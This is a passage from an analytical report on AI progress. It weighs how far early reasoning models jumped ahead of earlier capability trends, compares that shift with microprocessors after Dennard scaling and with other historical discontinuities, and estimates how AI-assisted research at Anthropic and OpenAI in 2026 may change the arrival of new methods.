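The "years early" rows subtract the time that passed after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release, about 0.2 years for o1-mini and 0.5 for o1.

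The choice of earlier rate of progress affects the result more than the errors in the two scores do. At 6 points a year, using the full 90% ranges for the scores, o1-mini came 0.3 to 1.1 years early and o1 came 1.3 to 1.8 years early. Halving the rate doubles the progress, measured in years, that each model brought.

Both rates are defensible. The frontier rose only 3.8 points in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 3 a year. Epoch AI's 6 a year comes from a line through ten non-reasoning models, five of which came out after o1-preview. The best non-reasoning score rose at about 11 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. So non-reasoning models also seem to have improved faster after mid-2024, perhaps because developers used some of the same training on them. Including the later models makes the old trend look steeper than it was,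 and the jump smaller.

On the other hand, the estimate of 3 points a year relies heavily on GPT-4's score of 126.2, which has a 90% range of 120.8 to 130.1. If the score were at the bottom of that range, the earlier rate would be about 7 points a year and o1 would have come 1.2 years early. If it were at the top, there would have been no progress before o1, and the formula for how early o1 came would divide by zero.

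None of these figures is close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity. The top of o1's range, at the slower rate, gives 4.1 years. That is a large surprise for a company planning its next two years, and is similar to the few years by which Grace thinks AlexNet was ahead of the trend in image recognition.

### How much of the lead was the jump

Epoch AI's two fitted lines provide a different measurement that doesn't depend on any single model being typical. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line was at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap was equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

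o1-mini itself was four points above the non-reasoning line, or about eight months ahead. Epoch AI's 90% band for the next record-setting non-reasoning model ran from 127.4 to 137.8 in mid-September, so o1-mini's score fell inside it. Somebody who knew only the scores could have taken o1-mini for an unusually good model of the old kind. They couldn't have done so with o1, which scored 142.7 when the top of the band was 139.2. It was about 16 months ahead of the line.

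The faster slope soon mattered more than the jump. The reasoning line gains nearly 8 points a year on the old line, so the initial gap had doubled within about seven months. By June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the index, the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the old line would have been, a lead of nearly three years. The initial jump accounted for about a quarter of that lead.

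In public, then, the new curve started above the old one, although OpenAI's weaker early versions of o1 had probably crossed it lower down.

### A jump that shrinks as models fill the gap

On individual benchmarks, the size of a jump depends a lot on which earlier models the chart includes. On GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, the published scores are about 36% for GPT-4, 54% for GPT-4o and 73% for o1-preview. OpenAI's models alone gained about 15 points a year until May 2024, then about 20 points in four months. By the years-early formula, o1-preview came about eleven months ahead of that trend.

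Anthropic's models fill much of the gap before o1-preview. Claude 3 Opus scored 50% in early 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59% in June. Including them steepens the earlier trend to about 19 points a year, shrinks the step up to o1-preview from 20 points to 14, and cuts o1-preview's lead over the trend to about six months. Six weeks after o1-preview's release, Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 65% without long written reasoning, 8 points below o1-preview.

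The same thing could happen with any benchmark whose early charts compare one company's successive flagship models. But there is still a jump when o1-preview is compared with all the models available in September 2024. Its gain was the largest since Claude 3 Opus, and its lead on AIME was far wider.

### The gain in units of compute

In its comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, Epoch AI also estimated a compute-equivalent gain of about ten, meaning that a developer would have needed about ten times as much pretraining compute to get the same improvement without the new training.

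At the earlier rate of about 11.2-fold growth in effective compute a year, a tenfold gain equals about 11 months of progress. If we count only growth in physical compute, about fourfold a year, it equals 20 months. On ECI, o1 was 16 months ahead of the trend line for non-reasoning models, which falls between these two figures. The two methods share some benchmarks, so they don't confirm each other as strongly as separate measurements would. The estimate also leaves out the extra compute o1 uses to write out its reasoning for each answer.

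A tenfold gain is large for one change in method, but developers had made gains of that size before by building bigger models. GPT-4 took far more than ten times as much compute as GPT-3. o1 was unusual because OpenAI got the improvement without a much larger training run.

### When the trend changed

If reasoning models caused the speed-up, it should have started in September 2024, when o1-preview was released. Several fits put it earlier. An analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that had held the ECI record since late 2021. In the best fit, the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the data, 90% of the fits put the change between 17 March 2023 and 19 August 2024.

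This does not rule out reasoning models as the cause, because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, so the fit can't represent a jump. If the level suddenly rises, the steeper line has to start early to reach the higher level.

Epoch AI's later pair of lines shows how large the effect can be. Suppose those lines are exactly right, and progress jumped by 4.7 points on 12 September and then ran at 14.2 points a year instead of 6.4. If we extend the steeper line backwards, the gap between the two shrinks by 7.8 points a year, so they meet 4.7 ÷ 7.8 = 0.6 years before the jump, in early February 2024. A fitted bend in April is therefore compatible with a jump in September.

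The same analysis by Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up in METR's time-horizon data, about 40% compared with 90% on ECI, and gave it a different date, October 2024. A forum analysis of METR's data found a bend in spring 2024. Its author refitted the lines thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the points. The bend fell between late February and early May 2024 in the middle half of these trials, but in some it fell as early as the start of 2023. One reader with long experience of the method warned that the position of such a bend is often unstable.

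These disagreements are normal with so little data. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first report suggested, from only six data points, that time horizons might have begun to double every three to five months in 2024, rather than every seven. METR later added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and still found the faster doubling.

The statistical evidence for some change in pace on ECI is decent but not overwhelming. The data favoured Epoch AI's bent line over a single straight line by a Bayes factor of 5.7, which includes a penalty for the bent line's extra parameters. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should therefore give the bent line about an 85% chance. Epoch AI had not yet compared it with a smooth exponential, the alternative that matters most for whether progress was continuous. The evidence that the pace changed is much stronger than the evidence about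 when it changed, or whether the change took days or a year.

### What happened in spring 2024

There is also reason to think that something changed before o1-preview. The largest increase of 2024 in METR's time horizons, which Epoch AI's analysis lists by model, came with a model that did not produce long written reasoning.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 9 minutes (4 to 16) |
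| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes (9 to 34) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes (12 to 41) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 30 minutes (14 to 59) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes (18 to 84) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled the best earlier time horizon. o1-preview, the first public reasoning model, improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon by a fifth, and the updated Sonnet overtook o1-preview six weeks later. At one doubling every seven months, a gain of a fifth should take less than two months. o1-preview came almost three months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it was slightly behind the trend on this measure.

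o1 was only about six weeks ahead of that trend measured from the June Sonnet. And from GPT-4 in March 2023 to o1 in December 2024, the horizon doubled every 7.4 months on average, so o1 brought the frontier back almost exactly to the old trend after a slow year. The real change came afterwards. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon doubled about every four months.

The ranges in the table overlap so much that the order of any two neighbours could be wrong. Still, METR tests models mostly on software tasks, where Anthropic's models were strongest. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet owed some of its skill to reinforcement learning on code that passes tests, as several observers suspected at the time, then part of the new paradigm reached the public in an ordinary chat model months before o1-preview. The transition would then have been more gradual than the arrival of long written reasoning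 made it look. Anthropic hasn't published enough about that model's training to settle this.

### One speed-up for each company

A different explanation is that the record-holder changed. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the ECI frontier by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled, which put its models at the frontier for a while, so its trend and the industry's became nearly the same. Anthropic's pace showed no change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025.

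Epoch AI's scores support this for 2024. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to an updated GPT-4o in August 2024, OpenAI's best score rose from 126.2 to 129.1, or about 2 points a year. From o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it rose by almost 16 points a year. That is far more than a doubling, but the slow earlier rate again depends on GPT-4's score, which is uncertain. If GPT-4's score were at the bottom of its range, the earlier rate would have been about 6 points a year.

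OpenAI's pretraining record suggests the plateau was real. The only bend Cotra and Denain find in the company's loss came long after capability sped up in 2024. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but differ by 18 points on Epoch AI's current scores. For OpenAI, then, the 2024 change was a paradigm handoff by this report's definition.

Anthropic's record looks very different, with its models gaining about 11 points a year between Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. If that was the ordinary pace of progress, o1-mini came about four months early and o1 about eight months early. Claude 2's score is also uncertain. If the true score was at the top of its range, Anthropic's pace was under 7 points a year, close to Epoch AI's figure for all non-reasoning models.

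Anthropic's switch to reasoning models barely disturbed its trend. A straight line from Claude 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, gives 139.6 for late February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's first reasoning model, came out and scored 141.8. That put the model about two months ahead of the line, and the next few models fell back towards the trend. Anthropic had the advantage of seeing o1 and DeepSeek's R1 first, so it could prepare for a change that surprised others.

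This helps explain the bend that several fits find in spring 2024. OpenAI's models were improving slowly and Anthropic's quickly, and the lead alternated between them from February, when Claude 3 Opus slightly surpassed GPT-4. The frontier gets steeper when a company that is improving faster takes the lead, even if neither company has changed its pace. A bend in the frontier in April could therefore reflect Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, followed by a jump when OpenAI released o1.

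nostalgebraist's argument bears mainly on Anthropic's later speed-up. Many people attribute it to coding agents that help with AI research, an explanation nobody offered in 2024, when agents weren't good enough. But the frontier hasn't doubled its pace twice. Each company has sped up once, by a similar amount, and followed a roughly straight line before and after. nostalgebraist therefore asks why we shouldn't see Anthropic's speed-up as the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

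Anthropic's record doesn't clearly show a jump from reasoning models. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in February 2025, but the company's pace of improvement didn't change for about another seven months. If reasoning training caused the later speedup, the gain would have to come from the scale of that training, which Anthropic may have increased later than OpenAI did. The size of the speedup is also uncertain. By Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic's pace after Claude Sonnet 4.5 was between 16 and 22 points a year, depending on which mid-2026 model ends the series, compared with about 12 before. That is an increase of a third to four-fifths, based on less than a year of data.

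Even so, the new paradigm produced a large jump in 2024 at OpenAI, whose older method had nearly stopped improving its products, and hardly any at Anthropic, whose products were still improving steadily. The frontier jumped by somewhere between several months and a few years of progress because OpenAI also happened to release the new method first. Had Anthropic released the first reasoning model and improved at the rate it actually did, the public record might have shown little more than a steeper slope.

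## What happened to microprocessors after Dennard scaling ended

The public record of reasoning models covers little more than two years, which is too short to show how a change of paradigm turns out. Microprocessors went through a comparable change around 2004. For decades, chip makers had improved them by shrinking their transistors, and performance had followed smooth curves. Then Dennard scaling, an important part of that method, ended, and further gains had to come from elsewhere. Engineers kept measuring performance, so we have two decades of data on what followed.

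### The rule that made chips faster

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A processor contains millions or billions of them, and its clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor, k. The smaller transistor switches k times as fast. Its current and voltage both fall by a factor of k, so it uses 1/k² as much power. It also takes up 1/k² of the area, so k² as many fit in the same space:

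power per unit of area = k² transistors × 1/k² of the power each = no change

They tested this with k = 5, which shortened the transistor's channel from 5 micrometres to 1. Once they rescaled the voltages and currents, the small transistor behaved much like the large one.

Chip makers typically used a k of about 1.4 for each new generation, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). That doubled the number of transistors in a given area of silicon and allowed a 40% faster clock, so the same area could do up to 2.7 times as much work (1.4³) for the same power. Like the scaling law for pretraining, the rule gave companies a good idea of what their next investment would buy.

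### Why the rule broke

Transistors leak a little current even when switched off, because heat always gives a few electrons enough energy to get past the barrier. The leakage rises about tenfold each time engineers lower the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, by 100 millivolts, and shrinking the transistor doesn't change this. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible. Four generations of Dennard's rule would lower them to about 210 millivolts and raise the leakage roughly 800,000-fold. Dennard and colleagues noted in the original paper that this behaviour didn't scale, 30 years before it became a problem for the industry.

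Leakage started to affect a chip's total power when features reached about 90 nanometres, and engineers largely stopped lowering voltages. The energy needed to switch a transistor depends on the square of the voltage, so it now fell by a factor of about 1.4 each generation instead of 1.4³. A chip with twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often and using 1/1.4 of the energy per switch, therefore needed twice the power.

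By the time Dennard scaling ended, chip makers had little room to increase power use. In *CPU DB*, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues collected data on 790 processors from 17 manufacturers and found that designers had raised clock speeds much faster than transistor speeds, partly by splitting work into shorter stages. Without this extra increase, they estimate, the chips of about 2012 would have run at only around 500 megahertz. Power per unit of area rose more than 32-fold from the mid-1980s to 2005. The National Research Council puts the limit for cooling a chip with air at about 130 watts.

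Microprocessors had improved quickly partly by using more electrical power, which couldn't keep rising. AI has a similar weakness, because most of the growth in the compute of the largest training systems comes from higher spending.

### How far the old measure slowed

Engineers usually compare processors on SPEC, a suite of standard programs. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2026), the opening chapter of a standard textbook, traces the fastest scores back to 1978. The doubling times in the table are calculated from the chapter's yearly growth rates.

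| Period | Yearly gain | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1986 to 2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003 to 2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011 to 2015 | under 12% | over 6 years |
| Since 2015 | 9% | 8 years |

The last figure corrects the one in the previous edition, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), which was 3.5% a year since 2015, or doubling every 20 years. That estimate was based on only the first few years of the period. A few poor years after a trend breaks can make the slowdown look worse than it turns out to be, which is a reason for caution about any plateau in AI that has lasted a year or two.

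These rates also overstate how much a single processor improved. Since 2007, the fastest scores have relied on compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) that automatically split work among several processors. Compilers improved in other ways too, and Danowitz and colleagues report that scores on one SPEC program rose 18-fold with no change in the hardware.

*A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) tracks the speed of work that runs on one processor, using adjusted scores. Performance rose 28-fold from 1996 to 2004, or about 52% a year. From February 2004 to June 2011, the score rose from 8.1 to 31.7, or about 20% a year. The 2011 chip had a slower clock than the 2004 one (2.9 gigahertz against 3.2), so the whole gain came from doing more work per clock cycle.

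Clock speed nearly stopped rising. Hennessy (2020) reports that it rose from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz over 40 years, but the fastest chips had already reached 3.2 gigahertz by 2003. One of the most recent chips in the textbook's chart also runs at 3.2 gigahertz, though it can reach 5.1 gigahertz in bursts.

### Several processors instead of one

In 2004, Intel cancelled its projects for faster single processors and joined other companies in putting several processors, called cores, on each chip, because this was more efficient. Doubling the transistors in a single processor made it only about 50% faster, by a rule of thumb Intel's engineers used, and the trend Danowitz and colleagues fitted implies about 29%. Two cores can do twice as much work as one if the work divides neatly between them.

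Most programs don't divide neatly. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from n cores when a share p of the work can run in parallel and the rest has to run in sequence:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

If 95% of a program can run in parallel, 16 cores make it 9.1 times as fast and 64 cores make it 15.4 times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than 20 times as fast, because the sequential 5% takes as long as before. If 10% of the work is sequential, the limit is 10 times. Hennessy and colleagues attribute the further slowdown after 2011 partly to this limit.

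Cores also need power. Because voltages have stopped falling, each new generation of chips can do only about 1.4 times as much switching within the same power budget, compared with 2.7 times under Dennard's rule. The National Research Council warned in 2011 that multicore chips would reach their own power limits within a few years.

### Whether the handoff was a stall

How far a program had fallen behind the old 52% trend by 2011 depends on the kind of program. The table below combines the gain in single-processor performance from February 2004 to June 2011 with Amdahl's law for a four-core chip, and shows the shortfall for each kind.

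| Share of work that can run in parallel | Speed-up, 2004 to 2011 | Yearly gain | Behind the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9-fold | 20% | 4.1 years |
| 50% | 6.3-fold | 28% | 3.0 years |
| 95% | 13.6-fold | 43% | 1.1 years |
| All | 15.7-fold | 46% | 0.8 years |

These are upper estimates, since cores compete for memory and often slow down when all of them are busy. Even so, the pace hardly changed for highly parallel work. The old trend ended for good for programs that could use only one core, and a company that wrote only sequential software would reasonably have called this a stall.

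Neither group had a large jump. Among the chips with adjusted scores, the leader in June 2005 was a single-core chip that scored 10.5. The leader in July 2006 was a dual-core chip that scored 11.4 on each core, making it up to 2.2 times as fast on perfectly parallel work. That gain would have taken 1.9 years at the old rate but took 1.1, so it came at most about nine months early.

### Graphics processors and accelerators

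Graphics processors took parallel computing much further. They have many simple arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many pieces of data at once. This suits images and also neural networks, since training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Very little of that work is sequential, so Amdahl's law hardly limits it. Nesov's estimate that computing for AI gets about 1.4 times cheaper each year is consistent with this. That rate is well above the 9% annual speedup of general-purpose processors, though price and speed are different measures.

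Specialised accelerators do even fewer things, but do them more efficiently. In 2015 Google began using its first TPU, a chip built to run neural networks. It could do 65,536 multiplications and additions in each clock cycle. On a mix of six common tasks, it was 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor and more than 80 times as energy-efficient.

The TPU's 29-fold gain equals about 30 years of progress at 12% a year, the fastest that general-purpose chips improved between 2011 and 2015. This could count as a moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale. But graphics processors were already running neural networks and were closer to the TPU's performance, so the step up from existing hardware was smaller. The gain was also limited to one kind of work, like the narrow surprises that Shah and colleagues allow for in AI, and it came a decade after the handoff.

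Hennessy and colleagues now see specialisation as the only way left to improve processors significantly. The general-purpose trend has split into many specialised ones, and how much users gain depends on whether somebody has built a chip for their work. AI progress could split in the same way if reinforcement learning keeps improving models at mathematics and coding much faster than at work that nobody can check automatically.

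### Why the handoff was smooth

Chip makers invested late, as Yudkowsky expects companies to do. Researchers had argued for multicore chips since the mid-1990s, but attracted little attention while single processors were improving by more than 50% a year. According to the National Research Council, some other designs were probably also better for particular tasks, but cheap general-purpose chips improved so quickly that they soon overtook these designs.

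Microprocessors also had something like a compute overhang. Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as its older i486 would have been with the same manufacturing technology, but it used 23 times as much power. With the same power, 23 of the older cores could have done nearly four times as much work as one Pentium 4, a gain equal to about three years of progress at the old rate.

That gain came gradually because decades of software had been written for a single processor and had to be rewritten to use parallel hardware. Hennessy and colleagues describe this rewriting as easy in some cases and a major new burden in many others.

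Nobody had to rewrite old software to use o1, so unused compute can turn into capability much faster in AI than it did in microprocessors.

The handoff was also smooth because only one of the industry's two main trends had failed. Engineers could no longer lower voltages, but they could still fit more transistors on each chip, and multicore chips put those transistors to use. Hennessy and colleagues compare a chip with 1.17 billion transistors from their 2010 edition with Apple's M2 from 2022, which has 20 billion. That is a 17-fold increase, though the M2 has about a fifth as many transistors as Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would have given. The equivalent in AI is a new method that also improves with more compute, as reinforcement learning did. If the next method needed something scarce, such as expert judgments or slow laboratory experiments, more compute wouldn't help much.

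Chip makers and their suppliers also published shared roadmaps. The chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* takes its figures up to 2016 from the 2002 edition. By 2009, the roadmap projected that the clock speeds of the fastest processors would at most double each decade. Shared plans help suppliers prepare for a change, but Intel still had to abandon major projects in 2004. AI companies keep most of their plans secret.

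### Two discoveries that did bring jumps

High-temperature superconductors had no equivalent of the multicore prototypes. A superconductor carries current without resistance below a certain temperature. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, physicists thought until 1986 that this temperature couldn't exceed about 30 kelvin, and the leading theory appeared to support them. Then researchers found copper-based ceramics that broke the limit. One of them, YBCO, brought the 140-year jump of 1987 by superconducting at around 93 kelvin, warm enough to cool with liquid nitrogen.

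The record temperature jumped, but useful products came much more slowly. *The prospects of high-temperature superconductors* (2023) explains that current passes poorly between the small crystals in these materials, so manufacturers had to learn to line the crystals up. It took more than 15 years of gradual work to make practical conductors, even in lengths well under a kilometre. Makers of older superconductors routinely produce single lengths of well over 10 kilometres.

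Nuclear weapons were an abrupt advance in practice as well as in theory. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, and by 1960 about 5 million times (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*). Every earlier explosive had drawn its energy from chemical bonds, but nuclear weapons drew theirs from atomic nuclei, so there was no reason for them to start near the old trend.

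Nuclear weapons also had a threshold. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split other atoms. If each split causes m more on average, and m is below 1, one initial split leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − m) splits in total. That is 10 if m is 0.9 and 100 if m is 0.99. Once m passes 1, the reaction grows until the material blows apart or runs out. A slightly worse bomb may therefore not explode at all, instead of producing a slightly smaller explosion.

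Grace separates the sudden start of a chain reaction in one pile of material from the leap in the power of explosives, because people who compare AI with nuclear weapons often have the chain-reaction threshold in mind. A reactor can also cross that threshold slowly and under control.

Here too, whether there was a jump depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons let a bomber carry far more destructive power than before, but AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, although the evidence is weak.

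### What separates smooth handoffs from abrupt ones

Research on ordinary products gives some reason to doubt that transitions between technologies are normally smooth. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis followed 14 technologies in four markets, including computer displays and printers. They found that performance often stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply. The performance curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once or never crossed, so a new technology didn't reliably start out worse than the old one and overtake it once.

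This weakens the simple crossover account, in which a new technology starts out worse than the old one and improves until it passes it. It is weaker evidence about the best product available, because one technology can improve while another does not, and 14 technologies is a small sample.

Longer records show that a jump may begin a change in pace or a short burst. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, according to AI Impacts. Grace describes the Pyramid of Djoser as the beginning of a spurt in building height, but nobody surpassed the tallest pyramid for nearly 4,000 years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

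Early investment doesn't explain which of these transitions were smooth. The United States spent heavily on the atomic bomb before anyone knew it would work, and the bomb still brought an enormous jump. Chip makers neglected multicore designs for years, yet the move to them was gradual. Christiano and Yudkowsky both treat the timing of investment as one of the main factors in how sudden progress will be, so these cases are a problem for both sides of their debate.

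It seems to matter more whether a weak version of the new technology can work at all. A dual-core chip was useful immediately because it could run old software on one of its cores, while a partly built nuclear bomb was useless. It also matters whether the new technology draws on the same resources as the old one. Multicore chips used the same factories and transistors as their predecessors, so they started close to the old trend. Nuclear weapons used a source of energy that chemical explosives couldn't, and the new superconductors came from a class of materials that researchers had no theoretical reason to try.

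On these two tests, reasoning models fall between microprocessors and the atomic bomb, but closer to microprocessors. They build on ordinary language models, and weak early versions of o1 worked. The training did little for small models, which is a threshold like the bomb's but milder, and the jump was also much smaller than the bomb's.

A method like the one Byrnes expects would be closer to the bomb on both tests. The microprocessor precedent is therefore most useful for forecasting new methods that build on today's models, and of little use for forecasting one that replaces them.

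## How AI-run research could change the arrival of new methods

People did the research that led to each past change of method, including the move from pretraining to reasoning models. AI systems now do part of this research. If they shorten the average wait for a new method, long stalls should become less likely, but discoveries could still come either fairly steadily or in bursts separated by quiet years.

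### Doubling the rate of discovery

In the waiting-time model from the stall argument, if AI doubles r, the yearly rate at which new paradigms arrive, and changes nothing else, the chance of a gap longer than t years falls from e^(−rt) to e^(−2rt). The table applies this to the two rates used earlier.

| Average wait for a new paradigm | Chance that a gap lasts more than four years | Chance that a decade includes a four-year stretch without one |
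|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 45% | 89% |
| 2.5 years (rate doubled) | 20% | 64% |
| 2 years | 14% | 51% |
| 1 year (rate doubled) | 2% | 13% |

Long stalls nearly disappear if paradigms were already arriving every two years, but they stay quite likely if the wait was five.

Doubling the rate of discoveries doesn't make them much more regular. The gaps between them halve, so a four-year gap becomes as likely as an eight-year gap was. If discoveries initially come once every two years on average, the expected number in a decade rises from 5 to 10 and the standard deviation from 2.2 to 3.2. Relative to the expected number, the fluctuation falls from 45% to 32%. Each discovery is still as big a jump as before when measured against the old trend.

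Progress would become smoother if AI sped up small improvements more than it sped up new paradigms. Suppose each supplies half of all progress. If AI tripled progress from small improvements and doubled progress from new paradigms, small improvements would supply 60% of the total. AI seems likely to speed up small improvements more for now, because refining a known method involves more of the well-defined work that AI does best.

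### What METR saw at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They didn't try the unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that they could date each one by when most employees got access to it, so their record of progress didn't depend on when Anthropic chose to launch a product.

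Their main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers cut the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

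METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very unsure of the figure, and it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up.

Most of the support for the 80% figure is in evidence that Anthropic redacted. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. In August, Brinsa reports, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, but in the private version of the same document it gave a central estimate just below two and called a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated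 that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The estimate did surprise well-informed people. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

### From faster researchers to faster discovery

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Researchers mainly improve algorithms, which are only one source of progress, and they need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and the compute doesn't change, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour.

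We can put numbers on this with the earlier estimate that compute supplied about 57% of growth in effective compute and algorithms 43%:

overall pace = 0.57 + 0.43 × √(labour speed-up)

If AI accounts for 80% of METR's 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That would require algorithmic progress to be 2.7 times as fast and researchers to work about 7 times as fast. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and keeping the same pace then takes more labour. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

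None of this shows how much faster new paradigms will arrive. Large tests are scarce and small ones can mislead, so the search for a paradigm may depend more on compute than everyday refinement does. If labour counted for a quarter of the search instead of half, a tenfold speed-up of researchers would multiply the rate of discovery by only 1.8. That is close to the doubling in the table and much less than the speed-up the staff perceive in their own work.

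OpenAI's account supports the same view. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company wrote that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with those measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. A November 2026 report with the same main title examined where the agents' performance remained uneven. It found that agents completed 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The success rate on those research tasks had been 23% in March, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026).

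When agents speed up only part of the work on a new method, the rest limits the total gain, as Amdahl's law describes for processors. If agents made half the work ten times faster and didn't change the other half, the whole project would go only 1.8 times as fast. But this bottleneck can end abruptly. If the next model also made the other half ten times faster, the project would jump from 1.8 to 10 times its original speed.

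### One step or a steeper line

The scores of Anthropic's models in 2026 show a jump as well as faster improvement. Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. That is about five months of progress at the line's rate of 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only 1.0 point above the line.

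This looks more like the effect of a bigger model than of faster research, because faster research should have lifted both. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier, larger than Opus, and suggests that the jump might be temporary. Todd raised the same possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and pointed out that Mythos was a single data point.

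Later models have weakened the idea that progress jumped once at Mythos and nothing else changed, and Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the data quite well. So even a smaller acceleration seems to have come with a jump, which came from the old paradigm. nostalgebraist's alternative, that each company speeds up once as it scales up reinforcement learning, could explain the steeper slope even if AI contributed little to the research.

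The public index also shows some acceleration. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The earlier trend for reasoning models, about 14 points a year, would have reached 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead. An industry-wide speed-up of 1.4 times since October 2025 would produce a lead of about the same size, though the trend line already includes models from much of that period.

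The comparison assumes that Epoch AI didn't re-estimate the index between August and November. The index's two fixed points are well below 174, so a change in the mix of benchmarks could shift scores that high by several points without any change in the models. That could account for a six-point lead, so the lead is weak evidence by itself.

### How a threshold releases a backlog

Even smooth progress in AI's abilities can produce a burst of discoveries. People have already solved most of the problems they can solve, so the open ones are concentrated just beyond human ability. The first AI to exceed that level can work through all of them.

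Suppose that just beyond the ability of the best people, a field has 40 open problems for every ten points of ability. If AI gained ten points a year in tiny steps, it would solve about three problems a month. If it gained them in two releases of five points each, it would solve about 20 problems soon after each release and almost none in between. These bursts would shrink as AI reached problems that fewer people had worked on, because well-known problems are not spread evenly across levels of difficulty.

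Mathematics in 2026 looks like the start of such a burst. Huxiu describes a steady run of results on open problems since OpenAI's models reached a log-perplexity of about 0.76. OpenAI published its proof of the local smoothing conjecture in October. Within about a month, mathematicians at Anthropic, working with Claude, had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in around 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis as his example of a problem that resists years of effort.

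Two companies got there at almost the same time, which suggests a shared cause, much as a cheaper component can help several inventors at once. The companies' choices also explain part of the timing, since both aimed their strongest models at famous problems and could decide when to publish. Their announcements may therefore have come closer together than the underlying advances in ability.

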